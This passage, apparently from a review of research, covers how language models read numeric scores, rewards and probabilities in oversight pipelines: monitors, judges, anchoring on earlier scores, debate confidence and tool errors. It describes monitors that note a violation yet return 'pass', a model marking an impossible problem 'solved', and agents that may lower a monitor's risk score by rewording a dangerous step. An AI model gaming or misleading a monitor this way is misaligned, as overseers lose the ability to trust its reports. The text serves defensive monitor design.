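The models could evidently weigh the payoffs when that was their only task, so Wu and colleagues split the work into separate prompts. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −8 and a refusal 0, so answering was worthwhile only above 8/9, or about 89% confidence. Splitting the task raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, a large improvement but still worse than refusing every question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt helped very little.

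The replies suggest this was because the models did not always calculate what an answer was worth. In one reply, the model put its confidence at 95%, calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, and answered. In another, it had the same confidence but did no calculation, and declined because the possible loss seemed too large. Separate prompts made explicit calculations much more common and improved the scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. However, when the penalty was small and even a random guess would gain points on average, separate prompts lowered the average score because the models still refused some questions.

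Much newer models have shown a similar gap between calculating a limit and acting on it. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which were impossible because the load would make a steel beam collapse. The models had to report several quantities and mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 calculated the collapse load very accurately when asked for it separately, but it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. In one reply, it wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, then gave a result and marked the problem "solved".

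Some of the impossible beam designs were only slightly over the limit, and the original problems left one assumption unstated. Yang and Wang therefore wrote new problems, stating the assumption and specifying that the data were exact. Claude Opus 5 still accepted some impossible designs in full answers. When asked only whether the design was feasible, it rejected all the impossible designs and none of the feasible ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original test without needing the separate question, and they rejected no feasible ones.

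A monitor that summarises a transcript, rates it and returns a verdict in one reply could make the same mistake as Opus 5. It might describe a serious violation in the summary and still return "pass", and software that reads only the verdict would miss the violation. Asking for the verdict in a separate prompt is an easy precaution, particularly with older or smaller models.

Models can act quite consistently on their own risk ratings without a stated rule. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models rate the danger in simulated drone flights, emergency triage and investing, then choose how cautiously to act. Among trials with similar ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice 99.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 87.7%. Grok 4 was the least consistent at 80.3%. But the task stated no costs, so consistency can't show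 whether a model became cautious at the right point. The models also differed in how cautiously they acted at a given rating, so swapping one for another could change how a pipeline responds to the same score.

### Probabilities in words

Some monitors may report that misconduct is "unlikely" instead of giving a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's report may therefore assume a slightly lower risk than the model would assign.

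Petridis and colleagues also tested the return trip. They gave a model a number, asked for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asked the same model in a new query what number the phrase meant. If 73 became "likely" and "likely" became 78, the error would be 5 points. The average errors varied enormously:

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
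| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that ignored the phrase and answered 50 every time would have an average error of about 25 points, so the last two models did worse than that.

Some error is unavoidable because models use few different phrases. If a model's phrases stand for *k* evenly spaced numbers, each number covers a range 100/*k* points wide. A random number in that range is on average a quarter of the width, or 25/*k* points, from the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5's phrases translated back into nine different numbers, so its average error could not have been much below 2.8 points even with perfect consistency.

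A risk of 0.73 is only 3 points above a threshold of 0.7. Even GPT-5.5's average error is larger than that, so a pipeline that turns the score into a word and back could easily move it below the threshold. If one model writes the word and another reads it, any difference in how they use the word adds to the error.

### Do models distort probabilities in a stable way?

People often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this with a weighting curve. A common version replaces the probability *p* with

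*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, each probability counts as stated. When γ is 0.685, a value that earlier researchers fitted to people's choices, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and a 95% chance as about 85%. If a monitor had a stable curve of this kind, a designer could measure it once and correct for it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tried to fit such curves to seven models' choices in 35 pairs of lotteries. Prospect theory fitted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B too poorly to be useful. For the others, γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral 7B to 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, so no single correction would work for all the models. GPT-5 mini's γ was 2.9, which means it gave a 5% chance almost no weight, whereas people usually give small chances too much.

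The curves also changed when words replaced numbers. Wang and colleagues first measured the probability each model assigned to phrases such as "highly likely", then put matching phrases into the lotteries. The models' choices shifted even though the probabilities were meant to be the same. Part of the shift may reflect real differences in the odds, because the researchers had to pick the closest available pair of phrases and rescale their values to add up to 100%.

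Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values and switched off reasoning in the open models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. In their tests of 20 models, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this much less reliably, and their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses.

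The curves fitted in the same experiment may mean little, because Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and quite different curves could predict the same choices. GPT-5.1's γ was 0.81, which would make a 5% chance count as about 8%, although its choices closely followed the expected payoffs. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, GPT-5.1's γ rose to 0.99. They warn against treating these values as precise estimates.

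A model's output probabilities can also differ from the odds in its prompt. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and had GPT-4o name the colour that someone drew. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, but the correct figure was 50.2%. Red is the better bet, so the choice is sound, but anyone who read the 99.7% as the chance of drawing red would be misled.

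These studies don't show whether a model would treat a risk of 0.003 differently if the prompt gave it as 0.3% or as 3 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues replaced numbers with words, and Ge and colleagues replaced them with past outcomes. Both are larger changes than a switch in notation. The open models Atta-Duncan tested usually solved word problems correctly in several notations, but a model can convert a number correctly and still make a different decision with it. To test this in a monitor, a developer could write the same risk in all three ways, keep the costs and the rest of the prompt identical, and count how often the decision changes.

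## Learning from numeric rewards written in the prompt

A prompt can also include a number that rates the model's last action or answer, so that the model can try to do better. Researchers call this number a *scalar reward*. In oversight, software might show a coding agent the score its monitor gave it and ask it to try again. Models improve with such feedback, but much of the improvement may depend only on which answers scored higher. Models can also respond differently when every reward is shifted or multiplied by the same amount, which should make no difference.

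### Rewards in training and rewards in the prompt

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. One of the simplest algorithms uses the rule

change in weights = *η* × (*r* − *b*) × *g*,

where *r* is the reward, *b* is the average reward, *g* is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and *η* is a small step size. If the reward is 0.73 and the average is 0.50, the algorithm makes the answer more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.23. The model never reads the reward, so it can't misread it.

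A reward written in the prompt does not change the model's weights. The model reads "Reward: 0.73" as text and must infer whether that score is good and what to do differently. It loses anything it learned from past attempts once the record of them is no longer in the prompt.

### Trying again with past scores in view

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, call this second process in-context reinforcement learning. Their version works as follows:

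1. The model answers a question or attempts a task.
2. A program, another model or the same model with a different prompt gives the answer a number.
3. Software adds the answer and its number to a record of all past attempts.
4. The model receives the record and the task again, with an instruction either to try something completely different or to aim for a higher reward.
5. The model answers again, and the process repeats.

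One task was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. GPT-4.1 attempted the puzzles and, with a different prompt, rated each step 3 if 24 was surely still reachable, 1 if likely and 0 if impossible. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the steps were 9 + 10 = 19, 19 − 13 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10, and the rewards were 3, 3 and 0. The rewards show that only the last step was wrong, and multiplying 6 by 4 instead gives 24.

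With numeric rewards in its prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles at least once within 50 attempts per puzzle. It solved only 49% in independent attempts without feedback, even with a program to pick out any correct answer. This comparison matters because almost any model will solve more puzzles if it gets more attempts. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods that give the model written criticism instead of only a number, solved 47% and 44%. A program checked the final answers, so GPT-4.1 was getting better at the puzzles, not just rating itself higher.

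The method also worked on less tidy tasks. In a text-based simulation of science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. In another test, the model saw only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reconstruct their abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the model recovered. The reward reached 0.59 over 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. It doesn't penalise extra words, so part of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts.

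When Song and colleagues tried other models, their method did not always beat Self-Refine and Reflexion, although they write that it did so in all settings. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 80% of problems from a US mathematics competition with numeric rewards and 83% with Self-Refine. On a harder competition, Phi-4 did equally well with all three methods.

### Do the numbers matter?

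A model might improve just by seeing its past answers, whatever their scores. Song and colleagues tested this by setting every reward to 0, and performance fell. It also fell when they removed the rewards and asked only for a different answer each time. The rewards evidently helped, but setting them all to 0 also gave the model false feedback. In the Game of 24, a 0 means that a step has made 24 impossible to reach, so the model may have abandoned good first steps.

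Shuffling the true rewards among the answers would be a cleaner test. Song and colleagues randomised rewards in one experiment, but only to study attention in Qwen3-32B. They labelled each past story with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention it received. In 29% of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, attention was related to the reward, compared with 5% expected by chance. The model therefore reacts to the labels, but the experiment did not measure whether false rewards made its writing worse. Because it used only two values, it also can't show whether attention depends on a reward's size or its rank.

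Earlier work on models as optimizers gives some evidence about rank. An optimizer searches for the best solution to a problem, such as the lowest point of a mathematical function. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) describes an early method called OPRO, in which a model proposes solutions, an external program scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt.

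*Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) used a similar loop. The prompt listed past solutions in groups, ordered from worst to best, and gave each group a fitness score that measured how good its best solution was. The models, which included GPT-4 and versions of PaLM 2 and Llama 2, beat random search and another simple method on several standard problems.

Leaving out the fitness values lowered GPT-4's performance, which suggests that it used them. Putting the solutions in random order lowered performance substantially, even though the fitness values were still in the prompt. A model that used those values well could have worked out the order from them, so the models probably got much of their information from the order of the list. These tests covered only two problems, with five runs each.

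Lange and colleagues also replaced the long decimals in the solutions with whole numbers, because tokenizers split different decimals into different numbers of tokens. Allowing more possible values makes a search more precise, and on one problem the results improved as the number of values increased to 1,000. The results got worse with 10,000 values, which Lange and colleagues attribute to tokenization.

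### Multiplying every reward by 100

Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.75 and option B 0.50. Multiplying every reward by 100 turns these into 75 and 50, and A is still better. More generally, if each reward *r* becomes *ar* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, an average reward *μ* becomes *aμ* + *b*, and

*aμ*_A + *b* > *aμ*_B + *b* exactly when *μ*_A > *μ*_B.

Over a fixed number of turns, the change affects every strategy's total reward in the same way, so the best strategy also stays the same. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward and divide by the spread, which cancels the change completely. A model that reads rewards in a prompt has no built-in step that does this.

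Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested this with a game in which a model chooses one of three options on each of ten turns and sees the average reward each option has given so far. The rewards are 75, 50 and 25. In a second version, the researchers subtracted 100 from each reward, giving −25, −50 and −75. They made two more versions by dividing the rewards in the first two by 100.

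They measured regret on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. A player who tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 points out of a possible 500, a regret of 0.15. To make the game harder, Austin and colleagues sometimes gave the options misleading names, so that the worst was called "Highest Reward" and the best "Lowest Reward". Averaged over three versions of the story (slot machines, farming and clothes), regret with these names was:

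| Model | 75, 50, 25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | −25, −50, −75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The sign of the rewards made a large difference for OLMo and Qwen. When rewards were positive, the models often stayed with the option called "Highest Reward" without finding that another option gave a higher reward. With rewards of 75, 50 and 25, Qwen tried an average of only 1.7 of the three options in ten turns, but with rewards of −25, −50 and −75 it always tried all three.

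Dividing positive rewards by 100 roughly halved Qwen's regret and lowered OLMo's. It lowered both models' regret again when Austin and colleagues repeated the test with random variation in the rewards. Perhaps 25 looks like a good reward and 0.25 a poor one, which would encourage a model to try something else. Dividing negative rewards by 100 made almost no difference. They describe the effect of reward size as unclear. Each result comes from only ten runs per story, so the effect needs a larger test.

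In a separate experiment, Austin and colleagues fixed the model's first choice and varied the reward for that choice from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to switch after a reward below zero. Gemini showed this pattern only in the clothing story, when the options were real garments. Among rewards of the same sign, size had no consistent effect, though there were weak hints of a change around 1. Because the rewards stopped at 2, the experiment can't explain the difference between 0.25 and 25.

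The reaction to negative rewards, which Austin and colleagues call a bias, is partly reasonable because the prompt did not give the range of possible rewards. Someone who loses 25 points on a first try has some reason to hope that another option is better. The more serious failure is staying with the first option after a positive reward without trying the others. Stating the range and whether higher is better might reduce the effect of the sign, though Austin and colleagues didn't test this. Telling the models to explore and warning them that the names might be misleading made them try nearly all the options in most cases.

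Even a model that explores can give a reward less weight than its own expectations. In one run, Gemini was choosing shirts for a cold climate. A flannel shirt had earned a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, but Gemini later went back to the flannel because it suited the weather. It also rejected the tank top, which would have earned 75, as unsuitable for the cold.

### When £12 feels little better than 20p

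Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. These ratings are not evidence that models have feelings, but they show how a model turns an amount into a score. For gains, the researchers fitted curves of the form

rating = *β* × *x*^*ρ*,

where *x* is the amount and *β* sets the overall strength of the ratings. They fitted losses in the same way, with negative ratings. An exponent *ρ* of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating, and a lower exponent means that the ratings flatten out.

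When nine models judged each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, a model rates £12 only about 2.3 times as high as £0.20, although it is 60 times as much. Eight of the nine models generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses.

The researchers then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, more to compare with. They repeated the whole experiment with percentage changes in share prices:

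| What the model saw | Exponents for money | Exponents for share prices |
|---|---|---|
| One amount at a time | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One amount at a time, with its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All amounts together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The same two models spaced the same amounts almost evenly when the amounts were shown together, so an inability to read the amounts can't explain the flattening, and log compression in the models' hidden states can't fully explain it either. A prompt that shows only £12 doesn't indicate that £12 is the largest amount in the experiment. Rating all the amounts in one reply also changes the format, but the exponents rose in the middle condition too, where the models still gave one rating at a time.

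In a separate task, the models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. The others were less reliable, and GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles that were worth less on average.

Some of these choices require only ranking the amounts. A 50% chance of winning £10 and a 50% chance of losing £6 is worth taking because 10 is larger than 6. But choosing between a 50% chance of £10 and a sure £4 requires comparing £4 with half of £10. The prize is always larger than the sure amount, so a model that used only rank would take too many of these gambles. The five models that chose well must therefore have used the sizes of the amounts, even though their separate ratings were flattened.

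This difference matters when a model produces its own rewards, as GPT-4.1 did in the Game of 24. A model that scores its attempts one at a time may give good and excellent answers nearly the same score. Scoring them together might separate them better, but a developer would need to test this, because Marks and Vollberg studied ratings of money rather than answers.

### Understanding a problem and getting the sums right

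A model can also use feedback correctly but still fail because it miscalculates. Guo and Bereyhi asked o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to divide a fixed amount of power among many radio channels to send as much data as possible. The best solution gives more power to the better channels and none to the worst.

With 150 channels and a budget of 60 units, Gemini proposed a solution close to the best one. It gave one channel 0.6804 units, for example, when the ideal was 0.68038. But its numbers added up to 60.0105, so it was invalid. One of o4-mini's solutions followed the right pattern less closely and added up to 60.4482. In problems with more channels, the main error was returning too many or too few numbers. Scoring invalid answers as 0 would hide the difference between these slips and a failure to understand the problem. However, the prompt had already explained that balanced solutions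 work better, so the models did not have to discover the main idea themselves.

Guo and Bereyhi then allowed up to five attempts with feedback. On its first attempt, o4-mini gave a valid solution about half the time with 90 channels. With five attempts, it stayed above half up to 130 channels. The feedback mixed numbers with written advice, such as a warning that the solution was over budget, so the improvement doesn't show that the models learned from the numbers. Some of it would occur without any learning. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of being valid, the chance of at least one valid solution in five would be

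1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50.

### What an overseer can infer from an improvement

When a model's scores rise over several attempts, the cause could be extra chances, the record of past answers, the order of the rewards or their size. An overseer can separate these with a few comparisons:

| Compare | A difference in results suggests that |
|---|---|
| Attempts with a record of past answers and rewards, and the same number of independent attempts | the record helps |
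| True rewards, and the same rewards shuffled among the answers | the model uses the rewards |
| True rewards, and only their ranks | the model uses the gaps between rewards |
| Rewards from 0 to 1, and the same rewards multiplied by 100, with the range stated each time | the scale itself affects the model |

Rank is enough for many tasks, because the model only has to pick which past answer to build on. The gaps between scores matter when it has to decide whether a change is worth making. If three answers score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20, their ranks don't show that the first two are almost equally good.

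None of these comparisons shows whether the reward measures the right thing. Suppose a monitor gives a coding agent's plan a risk score of 0.73, and the agent sees the score and revises the plan, which then scores 0.40. The agent may have removed a dangerous step or just described it more reassuringly. To check, an overseer could have a second monitor score the commands in both plans without the agent's explanations, and never show the agent those scores.

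## How earlier scores and other agents' confidence sway a judge

An agent that gets a bad score may revise its plan and send it back to the judge. The judge's prompt often still contains the old score, either in a field of the record or earlier in the conversation, and that number can pull the new rating towards it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed about 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed about 45%.

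Language models show a similar effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found it in most of its tests on six open models, though the strength varied a lot between models. According to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models are easier to anchor when they have low confidence in an answer, even if the answer is right.

### When an old score is evidence

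An earlier score can be useful. If the first judge could open files that the second judge can't, its score gives the second judge information it couldn't otherwise get. The score is less useful if the agent has since rewritten the plan, because it describes the earlier version.

If the designer wants a second opinion, it is better to leave the earlier score out of the prompt, even if it is informative. Code can combine two separate ratings afterwards, but it can't remove the first rating's influence on the second.

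### Eight judges and a random score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested judges with earlier scores that contained no information. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 decent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models rated every text from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

The researchers used three prompts. The first gave only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which software drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The prior scores stayed below 4 because a real workflow would not send an accepted text back for revision. With four temperature settings and 100 calls for each combination, the researchers attempted 8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 ratings, of which 185,271 were valid.

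The texts never changed, so an unaffected judge would have given the same average rating with all three prompts. Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt with a prior score changed the results as follows:

| Judge | Change in rating | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
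| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in ratings was statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though for Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to matter much. The changes in acceptance for those two models could be due to chance. With only 20 texts, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the plausible range for Claude's fall in ratings is 0.25 to 1.14 points. Ratings of code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Newer models have since replaced the Claude and GPT models tested.

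The judges weren't told that the prior scores were random. An apparent rejection of the previous version is some reason to look harder for faults, so lower ratings alone don't prove that the judges were irrational. But a 1.0 should prompt more scrutiny than a 3.9, which was just below the acceptance mark.

### A bad score's presence and its size

GPT-4.1 did not make that distinction on one creative-writing text. Its average rating was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that, with a prior score, the probability GPT-4.1 gave to 5 as the first digit of its rating fell from 93% to almost 0, while the probability of a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%. These probabilities were nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

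GPT-4.1 appears to mark a text down whenever the prior score is failing, regardless of how low it is. If the model had moved its rating part of the way towards the prior score, a 1.0 should have lowered the rating more than a 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and two larger Llama models barely reacted to the prior score on the texts tested.

The number may not have caused the shift, because the same prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout. Testing a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would help separate these causes. The digit probabilities also can't show whether the rating moved from, say, 4.5 to 4.2.

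The size of the prior score did matter for a different text, a summary. GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score, a difference of almost 0.8 between priors of 1.0 and 3.9. The switch therefore describes GPT-4.1's ratings of one text well but isn't a general rule, even for that model.

### Reasoning, warnings and real labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the summary to test two remedies. They told GPT-4.1 either to assess each criterion step by step before scoring, or to ignore any earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision information.

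| Added instruction | Rating without a prior score | Rating with a prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect. Reasoning seems to have increased it, but only because it raised the rating given without a prior score. After the warning, the rating no longer depended on how high the prior score was, but it still fell by about as much as before. A developer who checked only whether high and low prior scores led to different ratings would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

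The researchers then used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Llama 3 8B had sorted 441 messages into three categories and got about half of them right. Without seeing the old labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 messages Llama had got wrong, but it corrected only 11.3% when the prompt included them. For the other 219 messages, replacing the correct old label with a wrong one lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and nearly all the additional errors matched the wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was evidently responding to the content of the label as well as its presence.

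The warning worked better on these messages. With it, GPT-4.1 was right on 74.4% of the 219 messages whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. But on the 222 messages that Llama had got wrong, the old label still lowered the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%.

Every old label in this test was wrong, so the test measures the harm of following old labels but not the benefit, which could have been considerable. Across all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 on its own was right about 49% of the time, roughly the same as Llama, so Llama's genuine labels deserved about as much weight as GPT-4.1's own judgment. Leaving the old label out still makes sense if the aim is an independent check, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing such irrelevant information wherever the workflow allows it.

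### A scored example as a reference point

A score for a different text can help a judge by showing what a 3 or an 8 looks like. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions with four candidate responses each. A judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and was counted correct on a question only if it gave the best response the highest score, with no ties. In some runs, the prompt also included a scored response to another question.

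When GPT-5.4 scored each response once, it picked the best response 71.7% of the time. Showing it a good response as an example raised this to 72.4%, and showing it a poor one raised it to 73.8%. An example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category, so the benefit probably came from seeing how the scale works in general. When the judge scored each response eight times and the software averaged the scores, the example no longer helped. Accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor response as the example.

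These gains are small and apply only to ranking. A scored example could also shift every score up or down, so a developer who adds such an example to a monitor with a fixed threshold should recheck the threshold on cases with known answers.

### When the judge can see other agents' answers

Other agents' opinions can also change a rating, and the direction depends on the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without statements from six named people about the question. Mistral 7B tended to raise its ratings when all six people were right and lower them when all six were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite on a set of questions about common misconceptions. Perhaps the contrast with obviously wrong answers raised their ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings barely changed.

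No single correction would work for all of these judges, and averaging their ratings could hide the problem. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first rate an answer without this context and then report whether adding it changes the rating. The two ratings should come from separate prompts, because otherwise the first can anchor the second.

### Confidence scores in debates

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Including a confidence score with each answer could help the group, because a model that is right but outnumbered could show that it is sure. This works only if confident answers are more often right and the other models take the scores into account.

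Models' own confidence often fails the first condition. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that open models grew more confident during debates even when they were wrong. A correct minority persuaded the group in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. Pitre, Hou and colleagues advise against using self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop.

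Correcting the scores before the models exchange them gives better results. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o mini debate with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. None of the models had extra training. Each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and a formula fitted to other questions converted it into a more realistic probability. On a test of general knowledge, the debates between GPT-4o mini and Llama reached 83.1% accuracy with these scores and 78.3% without them.

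Part of that gain came from how the software chose the final answer when the two models disagreed. It took the more confident model's answer if it had confidence scores and chose at random if it didn't. But each model's own final answers also improved. Llama's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.1%, so the scores, or the request to state them, affected the debate itself. Llama had scored 82.0% working alone, however, so most of its improvement only recovered the accuracy it had lost by debating without scores.

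Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that untrained models may ignore other agents' confidence or give it the wrong weight. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for correct answers and another for realistic confidence. If *c* is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the confidence reward is proportional to log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *p* can therefore expect

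*p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*),

which is highest when *c* = *p*. Overstating confidence lowers the average reward, and so does understating it.

Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26 to 17 percentage points for Llama and from 22 to 15 for Qwen, but the trained models were still far from perfectly calibrated. In debates between five copies of Qwen, training raised accuracy on the general-knowledge test from 72.7% to 76.9%, compared with 76.4% for a majority vote without debate.

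To isolate the effect of confidence, Zhu and colleagues also trained models only to answer correctly after reading the other agents' responses. When both kinds of debate began with deliberately varied answers, the models trained with confidence scored higher on the same test, by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. Confidence therefore seems to help slightly.

It is also unclear how much the trained models used one another's scores. During training, some stopped responding to the other agents and just wrote a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", but a model can write these without giving a confidence score of 9 more weight than a 3. A more direct test would be to swap the scores between agents and check whether the answers change.

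### Wrong outputs from tools and sub-agents

Judges and monitors may also depend on tools, or on a sub-agent that reads a long file and reports back. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put plausible errors into such outputs and measured how often 14 models repeated them in their final answers:

| Source of the error | Repeated the error | Repeated it on questions the model could answer without the tool |
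|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column measures over-reliance better because trusting a search result about an unfamiliar fact is often reasonable. The corresponding rates were 33% to 40% in a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6.

The models sometimes repeated an error even when their written reasoning identified the problem. When the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B accepted a wrong result from code, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time and the correct value 73% of the time. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered their acceptance of wrong code results from 40.2% to 30.4%. This instruction could help only to a limited extent because the software altered the numbers in every successful run.

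Numerical reliability scores had even less effect. Yang and colleagues attached a score of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 to wrong search results and told six models to take it into account. The models repeated the error 71.5%, 71.8% and 73.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% when there was no score. With the words "Low" and "High" instead of numbers, the rates were 70.3% and 74.9%, a slightly larger gap. Most of the drop came from GPT-OSS-20B, which repeated fewer errors after any label, including 0.95 or the name of a news agency. As with GPT-4.1 and the creative-writing text, adding the information mattered more than its value. A monitor that receives "reliability: 0.10" with a sub-agent's report may therefore trust it almost as much as a report marked 0.95.

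### Two judges in sequence

Suppose one judge reads a transcript and puts the probability of misconduct at 0.73. A second judge, reading the transcript alone, would have said 0.40. But its prompt includes the first judge's score, and in this made-up example it gives that score 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.40 ≈ 0.60.

Both judges now consider misconduct more likely than not, so they appear to agree. Software might treat this as confirmation and combine the two probabilities with a formula that Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give for independent evidence:

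*c* = *c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)).

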